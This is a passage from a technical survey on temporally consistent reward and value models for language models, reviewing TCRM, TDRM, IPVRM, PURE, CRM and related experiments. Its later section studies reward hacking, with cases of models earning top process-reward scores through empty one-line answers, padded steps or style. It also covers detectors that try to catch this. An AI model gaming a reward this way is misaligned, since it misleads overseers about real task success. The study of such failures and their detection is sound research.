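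The researchers used the TC-λ verifier to save computation in best-of-N sampling. Their program writes the first ten tokens of 2N solutions, keeps the N that score highest, finishes those and picks the best. It needed 23% to 33% fewer tokens than the standard methods for the same accuracy. This comparison doesn't measure the benefit of consistency, because the standard methods don't stop any solutions early. Stopping solutions early with the direct verifier might also have saved tokens.

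Balancing the data also changes what a verifier predicts. In the two-branch example, training on equal numbers of successes and failures would teach the verifier to output 0.50 for the prompt, 0.73 after A and 0.22 after B, instead of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.30. If the language model writes the next step, the verifier's average score after that step is 0.525, which is 0.025 above its score for the prompt. It would therefore fail a consistency check even if it had learnt its training data perfectly. A tester should ask how the developers selected the training answers before treating a small violation as a fault.

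### Reward models that predict their own final score

In April 2026, Nikulkov, a researcher at Meta, applied the same idea to reward models trained on preferences. His method, Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM), adds two penalties to the Bradley–Terry loss. For each answer in a preference pair, they are

smoothness: 0.1 × sum over prefixes of (score − next score)²

lookahead: 0.01 × sum over prefixes of (score − final score)².

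The next score and the final score are fixed targets. If the only reward arrives at the end and there is no discounting, the lookahead penalty has the same form as Monte Carlo training of a value model, with the reward model's own final score in place of the observed reward. The smoothness penalty has the form of temporal-difference training, in which each score is trained toward the next. For a single prefix, the two penalties together act like one squared error whose target is ten elevenths of the next score plus one eleventh of the final score. For example, if the next score is 1.4 and the final score is 3.0, the target is about 1.55.

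Nikulkov trained reward models on the Skywork dataset of about 80,000 preference pairs. He then measured how often each model scored the preferred answer higher when given only the first half of both answers. For comparison, he trained ImplicitPRM and a version of TC-λ adapted to preference pairs. The table shows this halfway accuracy, followed by accuracy on complete answers.

| Base model | Ordinary, halfway | TC-λ, halfway | ImplicitPRM, halfway | TCRM, halfway | Ordinary, complete | TCRM, complete |
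|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0% | 52.6% | 73.6% | 63.5% | 83.9% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3% | 54.9% | 75.3% | 57.6% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.4% | 64.5% | 78.0% | 78.1% | 90.3% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0% | 62.0% | 77.8% | 74.3% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.1% | 86.3% | 79.7% | 88.7% | 93.2% | 93.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1% | not reported | 78.3% | 88.9% | 93.5% | 93.6% |
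| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1% | 71.7% | 79.8% | 84.7% | 92.6% | 92.5% |

TCRM improved halfway accuracy at every size and hardly changed accuracy on complete answers. Nikulkov summarises the improvement as going from 50% to 88.9%, but at the size where TCRM reached 88.9%, the ordinary model scored 60.1%. ImplicitPRM has no consistency penalty, yet its halfway accuracy was higher than TCRM's on three of the Qwen3 models. Its accuracy on complete answers was much lower, between 78% and 84%.

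The gain also depends on how early a model can recognise the better answer. On HH-RLHF, the chatbot dataset that Xie and colleagues used, TCRM raised accuracy halfway through an answer from 53.3% to 66.1%. Accuracy on complete answers was only 72.5%, so the model had much less to predict at the halfway point. When Nikulkov trained the model on Skywork and tested it on HH-RLHF, halfway accuracy rose from 50.0% to 58.0%.

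On RewardBench 2, a benchmark of complete answers, TCRM helped most where the ordinary model scored low. It raised the score from 22.4 to 29.0 with Qwen3 0.6B, from 28.7 to 37.2 with Qwen3 1.7B and from 47.4 to 53.2 with Qwen3 8B. With Qwen3 14B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 8B, where the ordinary model already scored between 67 and 74, TCRM changed the score by only about one point, up or down.

### An audit of the trained scores

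Nikulkov also checked whether TCRM's prefix scores were correct forecasts of its final scores. He made three measurements at 100 positions in the answers, separately for preferred and rejected ones.

Early in an answer, the scores were too low on average for preferred answers and too high for rejected ones, and both errors shrank as the answers went on. Nikulkov calls this pattern intuitive, but it doesn't indicate whether the scores are biased, because even a perfect forecaster would produce it when answers are sorted by outcome. The data contain one preferred and one rejected answer per pair, so averaging the two curves would give the drift at each position.

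The mean squared difference between prefix and final scores fell steadily with position, but it did not reach zero because the marker that ends an answer often caused a large jump in score. Nikulkov explains that before the marker appears, the answer could still continue. This justifies a large jump only when the ending was uncertain. If a language model is 99% sure to stop, a consistent score just before the marker must already be close to the score after it.

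The clearest evidence of inconsistency is a positive correlation between the current score and the change from that score to the final one. For a correct forecast, this correlation would be zero across all answers. Here, high scores tended to rise further and low scores to fall further, so the prefix scores were too cautious. Splitting the answers by label cannot explain this result, because it would make a perfect forecaster's correlation negative. For example, among successful answers in the two-branch example, the score has 0.2 left to rise after A but 0.7 after B.

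Nikulkov concludes that the model does not fully use the information in its input. Another possible cause is that final scores spread out during training, so the prefix scores were predicting values that kept changing. TCRM's scores are better forecasts than an ordinary reward model's, but they are not yet a martingale.

### Consistency at the cost of accuracy

A reward model can reduce the gap between its prefix and final scores by moving all its scores closer together. Halving every score reduces the mean squared gap by three quarters without improving any forecast. In one experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, Nikulkov used only the lookahead penalty and varied its weight.

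| Lookahead weight | Accuracy on complete answers | Halfway accuracy | Mean squared gap to final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.6% | 53.4% | 11.41 |
| 0.01 | 92.7% | 77.9% | 2.13 |
| 0.1 | 88.3% | 66.8% | 1.74 |
| 1.0 | 72.8% | 68.4% | 0.23 |

At a weight of 1.0, the gap was 98% smaller than without the penalty, but the model had lost almost 20 points of accuracy on complete answers. Selecting for the smallest gap would have meant choosing the least accurate model. The smoothness penalty alone caused the same problem, though less severely. At a weight of 10, the mean squared change per token was 0.01, and accuracy on complete answers had fallen to 87.3%.

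Fixing the final score as a target does not prevent this, because the same network produces all the scores, so a change made for one prefix affects the others. In Nikulkov's published figures, accuracy was lower with the fixed target at six of the seven weights he tried, although he says that accuracy falls faster without it. At a weight of 1.0, for instance, accuracy was 72.8% with the fixed target and 83.8% without it.

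### Finding errors and saving memory

Nikulkov trained another TCRM on mathematics solutions with labels only for the final answer and tested its error detection on ProcessBench. Its average F1 was 44.9, compared with 43.2 for the best ImplicitPRM trained on the same data. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the best PRM trained with step labels in his comparison, scored 78.3, but it is also nine times larger and builds on a model specialised in mathematics, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. Two PRMs trained with step labels from the same Llama base model as TCRM scored only 28.4 and 26.6.

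The training data mattered far more than the choice between TCRM and ImplicitPRM. A TCRM trained on the general Skywork preferences scored 23.7 on ProcessBench. Letting the verifier reason in writing before it judges also seems to help more than either method. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a four-billion-parameter model that reasoned first started with an F1 of 63.8 and gained 13.9 points from training on outcomes alone. When the same model had to output its labels directly, it started at 47.5 and gained 0.7.

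Because a TCRM predicts its own final score, it can also replace the value model in PPO. Nikulkov tested this with Llama 3.1 8B on eight H100 GPUs. Using one frozen TCRM as both the reward and value model reduced peak memory from 75.1 to 54.8 GB (27%) and the time per training step from 66.4 to 54.1 seconds (19%). Scores from a separate reward model were about as high as with ordinary PPO.

He also had the language model Gemini 3 Pro compare the two models' answers to 1,000 prompts. It rated the TCRM-trained model's answer better in 33.7% of cases and the ordinary model's in 34.3%, a difference well within chance. This comparison used a different version, in which PPO trained a small add-on to the TCRM as the value model, so it does not directly confirm the quality of the frozen version. The version with the add-on saved as much memory as the frozen one but saved no time.

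These PPO runs used λ = 1, so an inaccurate value model would have made training noisier without biasing it. The penalty for diverging from the original language model was in the loss, not the reward, so the value model had to predict only the final score, which is what a TCRM learns to do. With λ = 0.95 or a penalty inside the reward, a frozen TCRM might do worse.

An ordinary value model took 20 to 30 steps to become accurate, whereas the TCRM was accurate from the start. Freezing the language model for the first 25 steps did not give the same benefit, because those steps used up training data without improving the language model. Yuan and colleagues had found value pretraining essential for long chains of reasoning, but answers here were limited to 1,024 tokens, and ordinary PPO worked without value pretraining.

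### Temporal differences with shaped rewards

Zhang and colleagues published TDRM, their method for training PRMs, in September 2025. Unlike TCRM, it uses labels that say whether each step is correct. The target for a step is

target = r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γ^(n−1) r_{t+n−1} + γ^n V(n steps later),

where r_t is a reward for step t, γ is the discount factor and n is 1, 2 or 3. The training program limits the result to between 0 and 1 and uses it as a soft label. The last step's target is the final outcome.

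This would be the consistency identity over n steps without the intermediate rewards, the discount and the limits, but the rewards change it a great deal. Depending on its length, a correct step gets a reward between 1 and 2, and a wrong step gets one between −10 and 0. With n = 1, the target for a correct step is therefore at least 1 before the limit and exactly 1 after it, whatever the next score is. The target for a wrong step is 0 unless the penalty is smaller than the discounted next score. If the program follows the published formulas, most one-step targets are therefore the original correctness labels. Longer spans add some lookahead, since a correct step can get a target of 0 if a heavily penalised step follows.

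TDRM's smaller TD errors do not establish consistency, as the section on tests explained. Neither does its smaller Lipschitz measure, which divides the change in score between steps by the distance between the network's internal states. A comparison by Zhang and colleagues suggests a simpler explanation for both results. TDRM gave much lower scores than the conventional PRM to prefixes that the PRM scored high, and about the same scores to those it scored low. Compressing the range of scores reduces both measures.

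For best-of-N, the researchers tested TDRM on MATH-500 with a reward model built on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, choosing among 1,024 answers per question.

| Scorer | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | 54.8% |
| Conventional PRM | 56.2% |
| TDRM, n = 1 | 58.4% |
| TDRM, n = 2 | 56.2% |
| TDRM, n = 3 | 56.8% |

The reported gain of up to 6.6% is the relative improvement from 54.8% to 58.4% over an outcome reward model. That model had no step labels, so part of TDRM's gain comes from the labels. The most informative comparison is with the conventional PRM, which uses the same kind of labels. TDRM's advantage over it is 2.2 points (11 of 500 questions) for n = 1 and between 0 and 0.6 points for longer spans. The n = 1 version is also the one whose targets depend least on later scores. In tree search, the reported gain of up to 23.7% is again relative to the outcome reward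 model.

For reinforcement learning, TDRM scored each answer once, near its end. This score made up 20% of the final reward, and the other 80% came from a program that checked the answer. With 2,500 training problems, all eight language models were more accurate when trained on the combined reward than on the program's score alone, averaging 44.3% instead of 42.2%. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 44.9% to 47.6%. Almost all of this gain came from AIME 2024, where the model solved 11 problems instead of 7.

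No reported experiment combined the conventional PRM with the program's verdict, so it is unclear whether temporal-difference training contributed to these gains. When each PRM was the only source of reward, the conventional one did better on average (38.5% against 35.8%). For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy was 45.6% with the conventional PRM but only 27.5% with the TD-trained PRM, which was lower than before training.

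### Supervising every prefix without a consistency penalty

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, trace the weakness of implicit PRMs to a mismatch between training and use. An implicit PRM scores an answer by the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities under two language models. This logarithm is a sum over tokens, so its partial sums score every prefix without extra computation. But training constrains only the total for a finished answer, not how that total is divided among the tokens. Rashid and colleagues had found the same gap in ordinary reward models. Gao and colleagues warn that the token scores may reflect formatting habits that happen to correlate with success.

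The Implicit Prefix-Value Reward Model (IPVRM) addresses this problem by dividing the sum for each prefix by the number of tokens so far and training the result to predict whether the answer will be correct. The target for every prefix is the answer's final outcome, and no part of the loss compares successive scores. In the terms of TC-λ, this is training with λ = 1.

The table compares IPVRM with the earlier implicit PRM. Best-of-N accuracy is an average over two mathematics benchmarks and over N = 4, 16 and 64.

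| Base model | ProcessBench F1, implicit PRM | ProcessBench F1, IPVRM | Best-of-N, implicit PRM | Best-of-N, IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 39.1 | 25.1% | 28.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 45.6 | 46.7% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9 | 34.0 | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0 | 38.3 | 20.3% | 20.7% |

The gains are large for finding errors and small for choosing finished answers, as one would expect if the earlier model's main problem was its prefix scores. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of prefix supervision, because IPVRM also divides by length and adds a margin that pushes successful and failed answers apart. The ProcessBench results also use only the sum for the current step, which worked better than the prefix value the model learnt to predict.

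Results also depend on which prefixes receive more weight. Weighting later prefixes more heavily raised best-of-N accuracy on MATH-500 from 45.2% to 46.5% with Qwen3-0.6B, while favoring earlier ones raised the ProcessBench score from 39.1 to 40.1. Gao and colleagues suggest that later prefixes help rank whole answers and earlier ones help catch errors early.

The margin makes IPVRM's scores unsuitable for a consistency check. With a margin of 1, the loss is smallest when prefixes with true success rates of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.3 score about 0.67, 0.90 and 0.19. If the first prefix leads to the other two with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the score falls by 0.06 on average, even though the average true success rate stays at 0.6. The researchers acknowledge that the scores are not strictly calibrated probabilities, and use them mainly to tell good prefixes from bad ones.

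Another test measured how well the change in score after one token predicts success. Across 2,500 possible next tokens, the change's correlation with the outcome of a single rollout was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Even a perfect model could have a low correlation on this test, because the correlation for a perfect forecast equals the standard deviation of the change divided by that of the outcome. If a token typically changes the chance of success by 0.02 and the outcome has a standard deviation of 0.5, a perfect model would reach only 0.04. A test with several rollouts per token would be more informative.

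IPVRM improved reinforcement learning without a consistency penalty. Adding it to a program that checks the final answer raised average accuracy from 14.5% to 16.3% for Qwen3-0.6B and from 33.5% to 36.3% for Qwen3-8B.

*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) objects to giving every prefix the reward of the one answer that followed it, because a prefix's value is the average reward over all possible continuations. It proposes matching only the aggregate of the prefix scores to the reward. The objection is weak because the noise in single outcomes averages out over many similar prefixes. Constraining only the aggregate also brings back the problem Gao and colleagues identified, because many different sets of prefix scores have the same aggregate.

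Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) link neighbouring scores more directly in *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling*. They start from the consistency identity, which implies that if the next token is very likely, the scores before and after it must be similar. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the token has probability 0.95, the two scores can differ by at most 0.05. Their loss trains both scores to predict whether people preferred the whole answer, and gives a prefix more weight if the next token was likely and the neighbouring prefix already predicts the label well. It does not enforce the limit on the difference between scores.

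This weighting favours extreme scores. Suppose two neighbouring prefixes belong to preferred answers 60% of the time and both correctly score 0.6. Preferred answers then get a relative weight of 0.6 and rejected ones 0.4, so the loss is lowest at a score of 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69. Repeating the calculation with each new score moves it towards 1. The ordinary preference loss, which has nine times the weight, may limit this effect.

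With 40,000 training pairs, the method raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of finished answers, from 73.0% to 75.8%. The method combines prefix labels with links between neighbours, so this gain cannot be attributed to consistency alone.

### Separating the two causes

Maystre and colleagues come closest to the needed comparison in their text classification experiments. They trained the same small language model on four datasets in three ways: with the true class as the target at the last token only, with the true class as the target at every token, and with TC-λ. The table shows accuracy averaged over the datasets.

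| Training method | After 4 tokens | After 16 tokens | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| True class at the last token only | 33.6% | 50.3% | 89.5% |
| True class at every token | 50.4% | 68.2% | 89.8% |
| TC-λ | 53.3% | 70.4% | 90.1% |

Supervising every prefix accounts for 17 of the 20 points gained after four tokens and 18 of the 20 gained after sixteen. Learning from later predictions adds the remaining two or three points. This gain is small but fairly reliable, since TC-λ beat direct supervision at both prefix lengths in all four datasets. It can also save a lot of computing power. On one dataset of medical texts, a model trained with direct supervision had to be about ten times larger to match TC-λ.

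Nikulkov's experiments with Llama 3.1 8B support the same conclusion. Halfway accuracy was 53.4% without penalties. At the weights used in TCRM, the lookahead penalty alone raised it to 77.9%, the smoothness penalty alone raised it to 61.1%, and the two together raised it to 84.7%. Training each prefix on the final score is therefore enough to get most of the gain, and adding the temporal-difference (smoothness) penalty contributes about seven more points.

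The balance depends on the weights, however. With a smoothness weight of 3.0 instead of 0.1, the smoothness penalty alone reached 82.1% but lowered accuracy on complete answers by about one point. A strong enough penalty on successive scores can thus pass most of the information back from the end of an answer, even if no earlier prefix has the final score as its target.

Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, trained models to predict during a task whether a robot would succeed. They proved that the true value function minimises the expected squared error of such predictions at every moment. They then compared temporal-difference training with cross-entropy training on the final outcome, using the same internal features of the robot's control model for both. Temporal-difference training gave lower squared errors for every control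 model and benchmark, averaged over 21 random divisions of the tasks. Learning from later predictions may help more in robotics than with text, because a robot can reach nearly the same physical situation from many different starts, as in the layered chain.

For value models of language models, both *Le Critique* and Yuan and colleagues favour λ = 1, which uses no later predictions. But Maystre and colleagues found the best accuracy on whole texts with λ between 0.8 and 0.98, which corresponds to looking ahead about 5 to 50 tokens on average. Their texts had fixed labels, while a PPO value model must follow a changing language model over much longer answers. Errors in its later scores could therefore persist for longer and outweigh the reduction in noise from a lower λ.

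## Whether violations warn of reward hacking

A language model that is hacking its reward looks successful in training, because its scores keep rising. Developers need an answer key, human judges or some other independent measure to find out that the model's answers have become worse. A consistency check that detected reward hacking without any of these would be useful. Whether a check can do this depends on where the error is and how training uses the scores.

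If the reward for finished answers is wrong and the prefix scores predict it well, there is no violation, as explained in the section on what a test proves. If the scores of individual steps are wrong, and training adds them up or a search program picks the highest ones, exploitation may show up in how the scores change. Violations can also arise because the language model no longer writes like the models that produced the scorer's training data. This happens both when its answers improve and when they get worse.

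### Answers that end before they can go wrong

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on problems from AIME 2024 with a PRM's score as the only reward. One of their PRMs was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, whose calibration Park and colleagues had measured. Within 100 training steps the average reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The language model had learnt to answer every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

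The sentence contains no mistake, so a score of 1.0 is right as a judgement of correctness so far, but it is wrong by almost 1 as a forecast of success. A check without an answer key would probably have missed this. The same PRM tends to give bare AIME questions very high scores, so the score hardly changes when the sentence is added, and there are no further steps to compare. Nearly all of the Bellman error appears at the outcome, which can't be scored without the answer key.

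*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao et al., 2025) reports the same behaviour with its own PRM. The language model ended up writing "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The paper explains that the PRM scores each step without information about whether more text will follow. Scoring the end-of-answer marker as a step could expose this hack, because a good forecast would drop to zero there. The PRM would first have to learn what the marker means, as TCRM does.

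Tiwari and colleagues also trained a language model using Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, which estimates the chance of success, with its last score as the reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%, or about one of the 30 problems. To see what the language model had learnt, they reworded its solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. Style therefore accounts for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% need not reflect better reasoning, since accuracy on the training problems hardly improved.

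### Adding up step scores

Suppose the reward for an answer is the sum of a PRM's scores for its steps. An answer with ten steps scored 0.9 each earns 9.0, while one with four steps scored 0.95 each earns 3.8. The language model can more than double its reward by padding its answers with extra steps, even though the PRM scores each step of the shorter answer higher.

The scores may be correct. If the longer answer has a 90% chance of success at every step and the shorter one 95%, all fourteen are accurate forecasts. The problem is adding the same forecast to the reward again at every step, which no test of the scores can reveal. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) warns of this problem with PRMs, which can let a language model earn excessive reward by repeating unnecessary steps.

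One of the remedies in that paper, called Delta, rewards the difference between the scores of adjacent steps. When each reward is the new score minus the old one, the intermediate scores cancel:

(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (V_last − V_{last−1}) = V_last − V₀.

If the prompt scores 0.60, the ten-step answer now gets a reward of 0.30 and the four-step answer 0.35, so padding no longer increases the reward. Developers can also use this calculation as an easy check for possible hacking, by recording both the total of the step scores and the net change in score for each answer. If the total rises during training and the net change does not, the language model is adding steps without raising the PRM's estimate of success. This may be harmless, for instance if the model is only explaining its work in more detail, so it is a reason to read some answers rather than proof of hacking.

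Paying for differences is a case of potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, state the rule as

shaped reward = original reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state),

where Φ, the potential, can be any function of the state. The theorem says that a policy that is optimal under the shaped reward is also optimal under the original one. Without discounting, the reason is easy to see. The added terms sum to Φ(finished answer) − Φ(prompt), and the prompt is the same for every answer to it. If all finished answers have the same potential, usually zero, shaping changes every answer's total by the same amount and leaves their order as it was.

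That condition often fails for language models. If the PRM's last score stays in the sum and there is no other reward, training maximises the last score. The theorem then gives no protection, and the policy can still gain reward by exploiting errors in that score.

### Paying for the worst step

Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, replaces the sum with the minimum. Each step up to and including the worst one gets the lowest score in the answer as its return, and later steps get zero. The ten-step answer above would get 0.9 and the four-step answer 0.95. In practice, they keep the usual sum but weight each score r by e^(−r/T), rescaled so that the weights add up to one. Their experiments use T = 0.1, which gives a step that scores 0.3 about 400 times the weight of one that scores 0.9.

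They illustrate the difference with a real answer that begins with three planning steps and continues with a flawed solution. The PRM reasonably scores the planning steps high and the wrong steps below zero. Training on the sum of these scores makes the planning more likely and the wrong steps less likely, so the language model learns to plan without solving anything. Training on the minimum makes every step less likely, the first wrong one most of all.

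Both runs that used the sum collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, their average accuracy on five benchmarks was around 30%, compared with 39.5% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training. The run that used the minimum and relied on the PRM alone, with no answer key, reached 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from rewarding only correct final answers. But reward hacking began in that run at about step 270, when the share of correct answers fell sharply and the PRM's reward rose. Cheng and colleagues saw reward hacking in every experiment that relied on the PRM alone. The 49.3% comes from the best saved checkpoint, and identifying that checkpoint requires problems with known answers.

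Supplying answers for 800 problems, a tenth of the training set, prevented the decline and raised accuracy to 53.3%. This is a practical alternative to a warning system, since it is often feasible to collect that many answers.

Any warning would also have to come quickly. In another run, which combined PRM scores with an answer checker, the language model began to write long, repetitive solutions that the checker accepted as correct. Training collapsed within five steps. Each step used 64 problems, so the betting test described earlier could detect a violation of 0.15 within one step, but it probably would not detect one of 0.01 in time.

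### A reward that cannot increase with length

Zhang, Shan and colleagues build their protection into the PRM. Their conditional reward model (CRM) estimates h_t, the probability that step t makes a correct final answer impossible, given that no earlier step has done so. The probability that a solution is still sound after t steps is then

S_t = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_t).

The reward for a step is log(1 − h_t), which equals log S_t − log S_{t−1}. This is potential-based shaping with log S as the potential, and the rewards add up to the final log S. No reward is above zero, so an extra step cannot raise the total.

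Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on CRM's rewards without an answer key and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. Its average accuracy was 48.5%, compared with 42.2% for PURE, 36.9% for a conventional PRM and 43.7% for a program that checks final answers. Nearly half of CRM's lead over the answer checker comes from solving four more problems on AIME 2024. With the conventional PRM, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell and the answers became long and repetitive. CRM showed none of these problems during the same training, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as more robust to reward hacking. The result is encouraging, but PURE also looked stable for 200 steps before it failed.

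The form of the reward matters as much as the model. Using 1 − h_t instead of its logarithm reduced average accuracy to 36.8% and made the answers much shorter. This is surprising, since a sum of positive rewards should favour longer answers. Taking the logarithm of a conventional PRM's scores also shortened the answers, which is easier to explain because each logarithm is zero or less, so without differencing, extra steps can't raise the total reward.

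CRM would fail a consistency check even if all its estimates were perfect, because S scores correctness so far, and any such score can fall but never rise. The researchers call log S the log-likelihood of eventually reaching a correct answer, but before the last step it measures only whether the answer has gone wrong so far. So a scorer can be hard to hack even if it is temporally inconsistent.

### Falling scores after selection

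Search programs keep the highest-scoring prefixes, which are disproportionately ones the scorer overrates. Similarly, the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that training concentrates on answers whose rewards are much too high.

Suppose the true values of competing prefixes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the scorer adds independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Errors then make up a fifth of the variance in the scores, so on average a fifth of a prefix's lead over the mean score is error. The highest-scoring of four prefixes is therefore overrated by about 0.05 on average, the highest of 16 by 0.08, and the highest of 64 by 0.10. If the errors vanish at the next step, the chosen prefix's score falls by the amount it was overrated.

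A consistent scorer would show no such fall, however many prefixes are compared, because each prefix's expected next score equals its current score. A fall after selection is therefore a violation. The regression described earlier would also detect it, with a slope of −0.2 in this example, but testing the selected prefixes measures the fall on the prefixes a search program would use. The test requires continuing the chosen prefix by ordinary sampling, because picking the best of several next steps raises the scores and can hide the fall.

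The evidence for this signature is indirect. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares search guided by prefix scores with repeated sampling of complete answers. As the number of samples grows, guided search improves more slowly and eventually falls behind. This effect is worse on difficult problems and on problems unlike the training data, where scoring errors are likely to be larger. These results fit the explanation, but they measure final accuracy rather than how the chosen prefixes' scores changed.

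Many errors persist from one step to the next. If a scorer overrates a confident tone and the answer stays confident, the next score is also too high. When 90% of an error persists, a prefix's score that is 0.08 too high falls by only 0.008 at the next step.

Temporal consistency checks can reveal only some of the errors that matter in reinforcement learning. When training rewards the final score, or score differences that add up to it, a language model gains only from scoring errors that last until the end of the answer. Consistency checks that don't use an answer key miss those errors. Errors that disappear before the end can mislead a search program or inflate a sum of step scores, but they also make the scores inconsistent, which the checks can detect. Consistency checks should therefore be better at warning of errors that affect search than of errors that affect training on final scores.

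### Drift when the policy changes

Training can cause violations simply by changing the continuation policy. The table uses the two-branch example, where the original language model chooses step A with probability 0.6, to compare two value models that are both consistent for that language model. One predicts correctness, and the other predicts the flawed reward from the section on what a test proves, which is also given for convincing wrong answers. Training then makes the language model choose the higher-scoring step 90% of the time, while the value model stays fixed.

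| | Value model for correctness | Value model for the flawed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for the prompt, A and B | 0.60, 0.80, 0.30 | 0.84, 0.80, 0.90 |
| Step that training favours | A | B |
| Average change in score after training | +0.15 | +0.05 |
| Correct answers before and after training | 60% → 75% | 60% → 35% |

Scores drift upwards in both cases, and the violation is larger in the case with real improvement. With a fixed scorer, upward drift means only that the language model has learnt to choose steps the scorer rates highly. Retraining the value model on the new answers would remove both violations but not the hacking.

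*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) recorded a case of over-optimisation. The agent, a three-billion-parameter language model, plays ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. A process reward model (PRM) learns to predict the result of each action from games played by the previous version of the agent. Training then rewards the agent for choosing actions that the PRM scores highly and penalises it for moving away from that previous version. With a PRM trained on 10,000 games, the agent's success rate began to fall after 400 training steps, dropping from 82% to 70%, while the PRM's average score on validation data kept rising.

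Choudhury tried to detect the decline without measuring success rates. He trained several PRMs on different parts of the data, presumably hoping they would disagree about bad actions, but their scores all rose together. He says how to detect the decline reliably without success rates is an open question.

Bellman errors must have changed during this decline. Assuming the scores estimate the chance of success, a 12-point drop in success would have lowered the expected total of the later Bellman errors by 0.12 if the average score had merely stayed level. Some of this change might have been visible before the end of a game. The game's response to a bad action becomes part of the next prefix, which gives the PRM a chance to correct its score that it may not get in a written proof. Choudhury did not report how scores changed within games, so it is unclear whether a drift test would have worked.

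Retraining the PRM on the latest agent's games helped. Over three rounds, success rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and then 88.1%. This suggests that the policy change was part of the problem.

### False alarms in a word game

A blog post, *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, examines how often an alarm fails to distinguish improvement from hacking. Temporal checks face the same difficulty, although this alarm is not one. In Wordle, a player guesses a hidden word and learns after each guess which letters are right and which are in the right place. The author trained small language models to play using a list of 156 words. A flawed reward gave more credit for correct letters in the wrong place than for letters in the right place. The author measured true quality by whether a model solved the puzzle and how quickly.

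The alarm comes from off-policy evaluation, which uses one policy's recorded games to estimate how another would perform. Each game gets a weight w, the probability ratio described in the section on tests, and a few games carry almost all the weight if the policies differ greatly. The effective sample size measures this, and as a share of n games its usual formula is

ESS = (sum of w)² / (n × sum of w²).

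The author recorded 2,000 games and treated any value below 0.05 as an alarm.

| New policy | ESS | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, with slightly different training settings | 0.64 | No |
| Benign, a much better player | 0.03 | Yes |
| Worse on both the flawed reward and true quality | 0.12 | No |
| Three policies that hack the flawed reward | 0.00 | Yes |

The alarm detected all three reward-hacking policies, but it measured distance from the old policy, so it also went off for the policy that played best and missed one that had simply become worse.

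The author then made a fairer comparison, between one hacker and a benign policy about equally far from the original, as measured by the variance of the weights. Four of six diagnostics computed from the records separated the two in the expected direction. To count as specific to hacking, a diagnostic also had to track the gap between the flawed reward and true quality clearly more closely than it tracked distance from the original. None met this requirement, though ESS came closest, with an absolute correlation of 0.44, below the required 0.50.

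The share of moves to which the original policy gave almost no probability looked more promising. It was at most 0.05 for benign policies, 0.12 for the worse player and 0.15 to 0.16 for the hackers. The author calls this a candidate pattern and notes that a hack made of ordinary-looking moves could escape detection.

These results come from one small model, one flawed reward and a single random seed. Seven attempts to produce hacking by reinforcement learning failed, so the author instead trained the hacking policies on the moves of a scripted player. The study therefore does not show how an alarm would behave as hacking gradually develops. Its main value here is the matched benign policy, because a temporal check that raised an alarm for every hacking policy would prove little without a benign one for comparison.

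### Errors that do no harm

A check can also correctly flag a wrong score whose error does not harm training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies which reward errors matter for policy gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO. It considers a simplified policy with one prompt and exact gradients.

Giving an answer the wrong reward is usually harmless if that reward is below the average at the start of training, because training does not make the answer more common, unless the answer is the best one. Underrating a mediocre answer can even help when it is much more likely than the best one, because training might otherwise settle on it for a long time. In the two-branch example, a value model that scores step B 0.1 instead of 0.3 fails a consistency check, but the error steers training towards step A.

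Errors on very unlikely answers also have little effect, but only for a limited time. Shang and colleagues prove that training stays close to its ideal course if the misjudged answers are unlikely enough at the start. The maximum allowed probability shrinks exponentially with training time, so the theorem guarantees little about long runs.

The direction of an error and the chance that training will lead the language model to it therefore matter more than its size, and an average Bellman error measures neither. To predict hacking, a tester should look for scores that are too high on text that the language model is becoming more likely to write.

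### Detectors that use other signals

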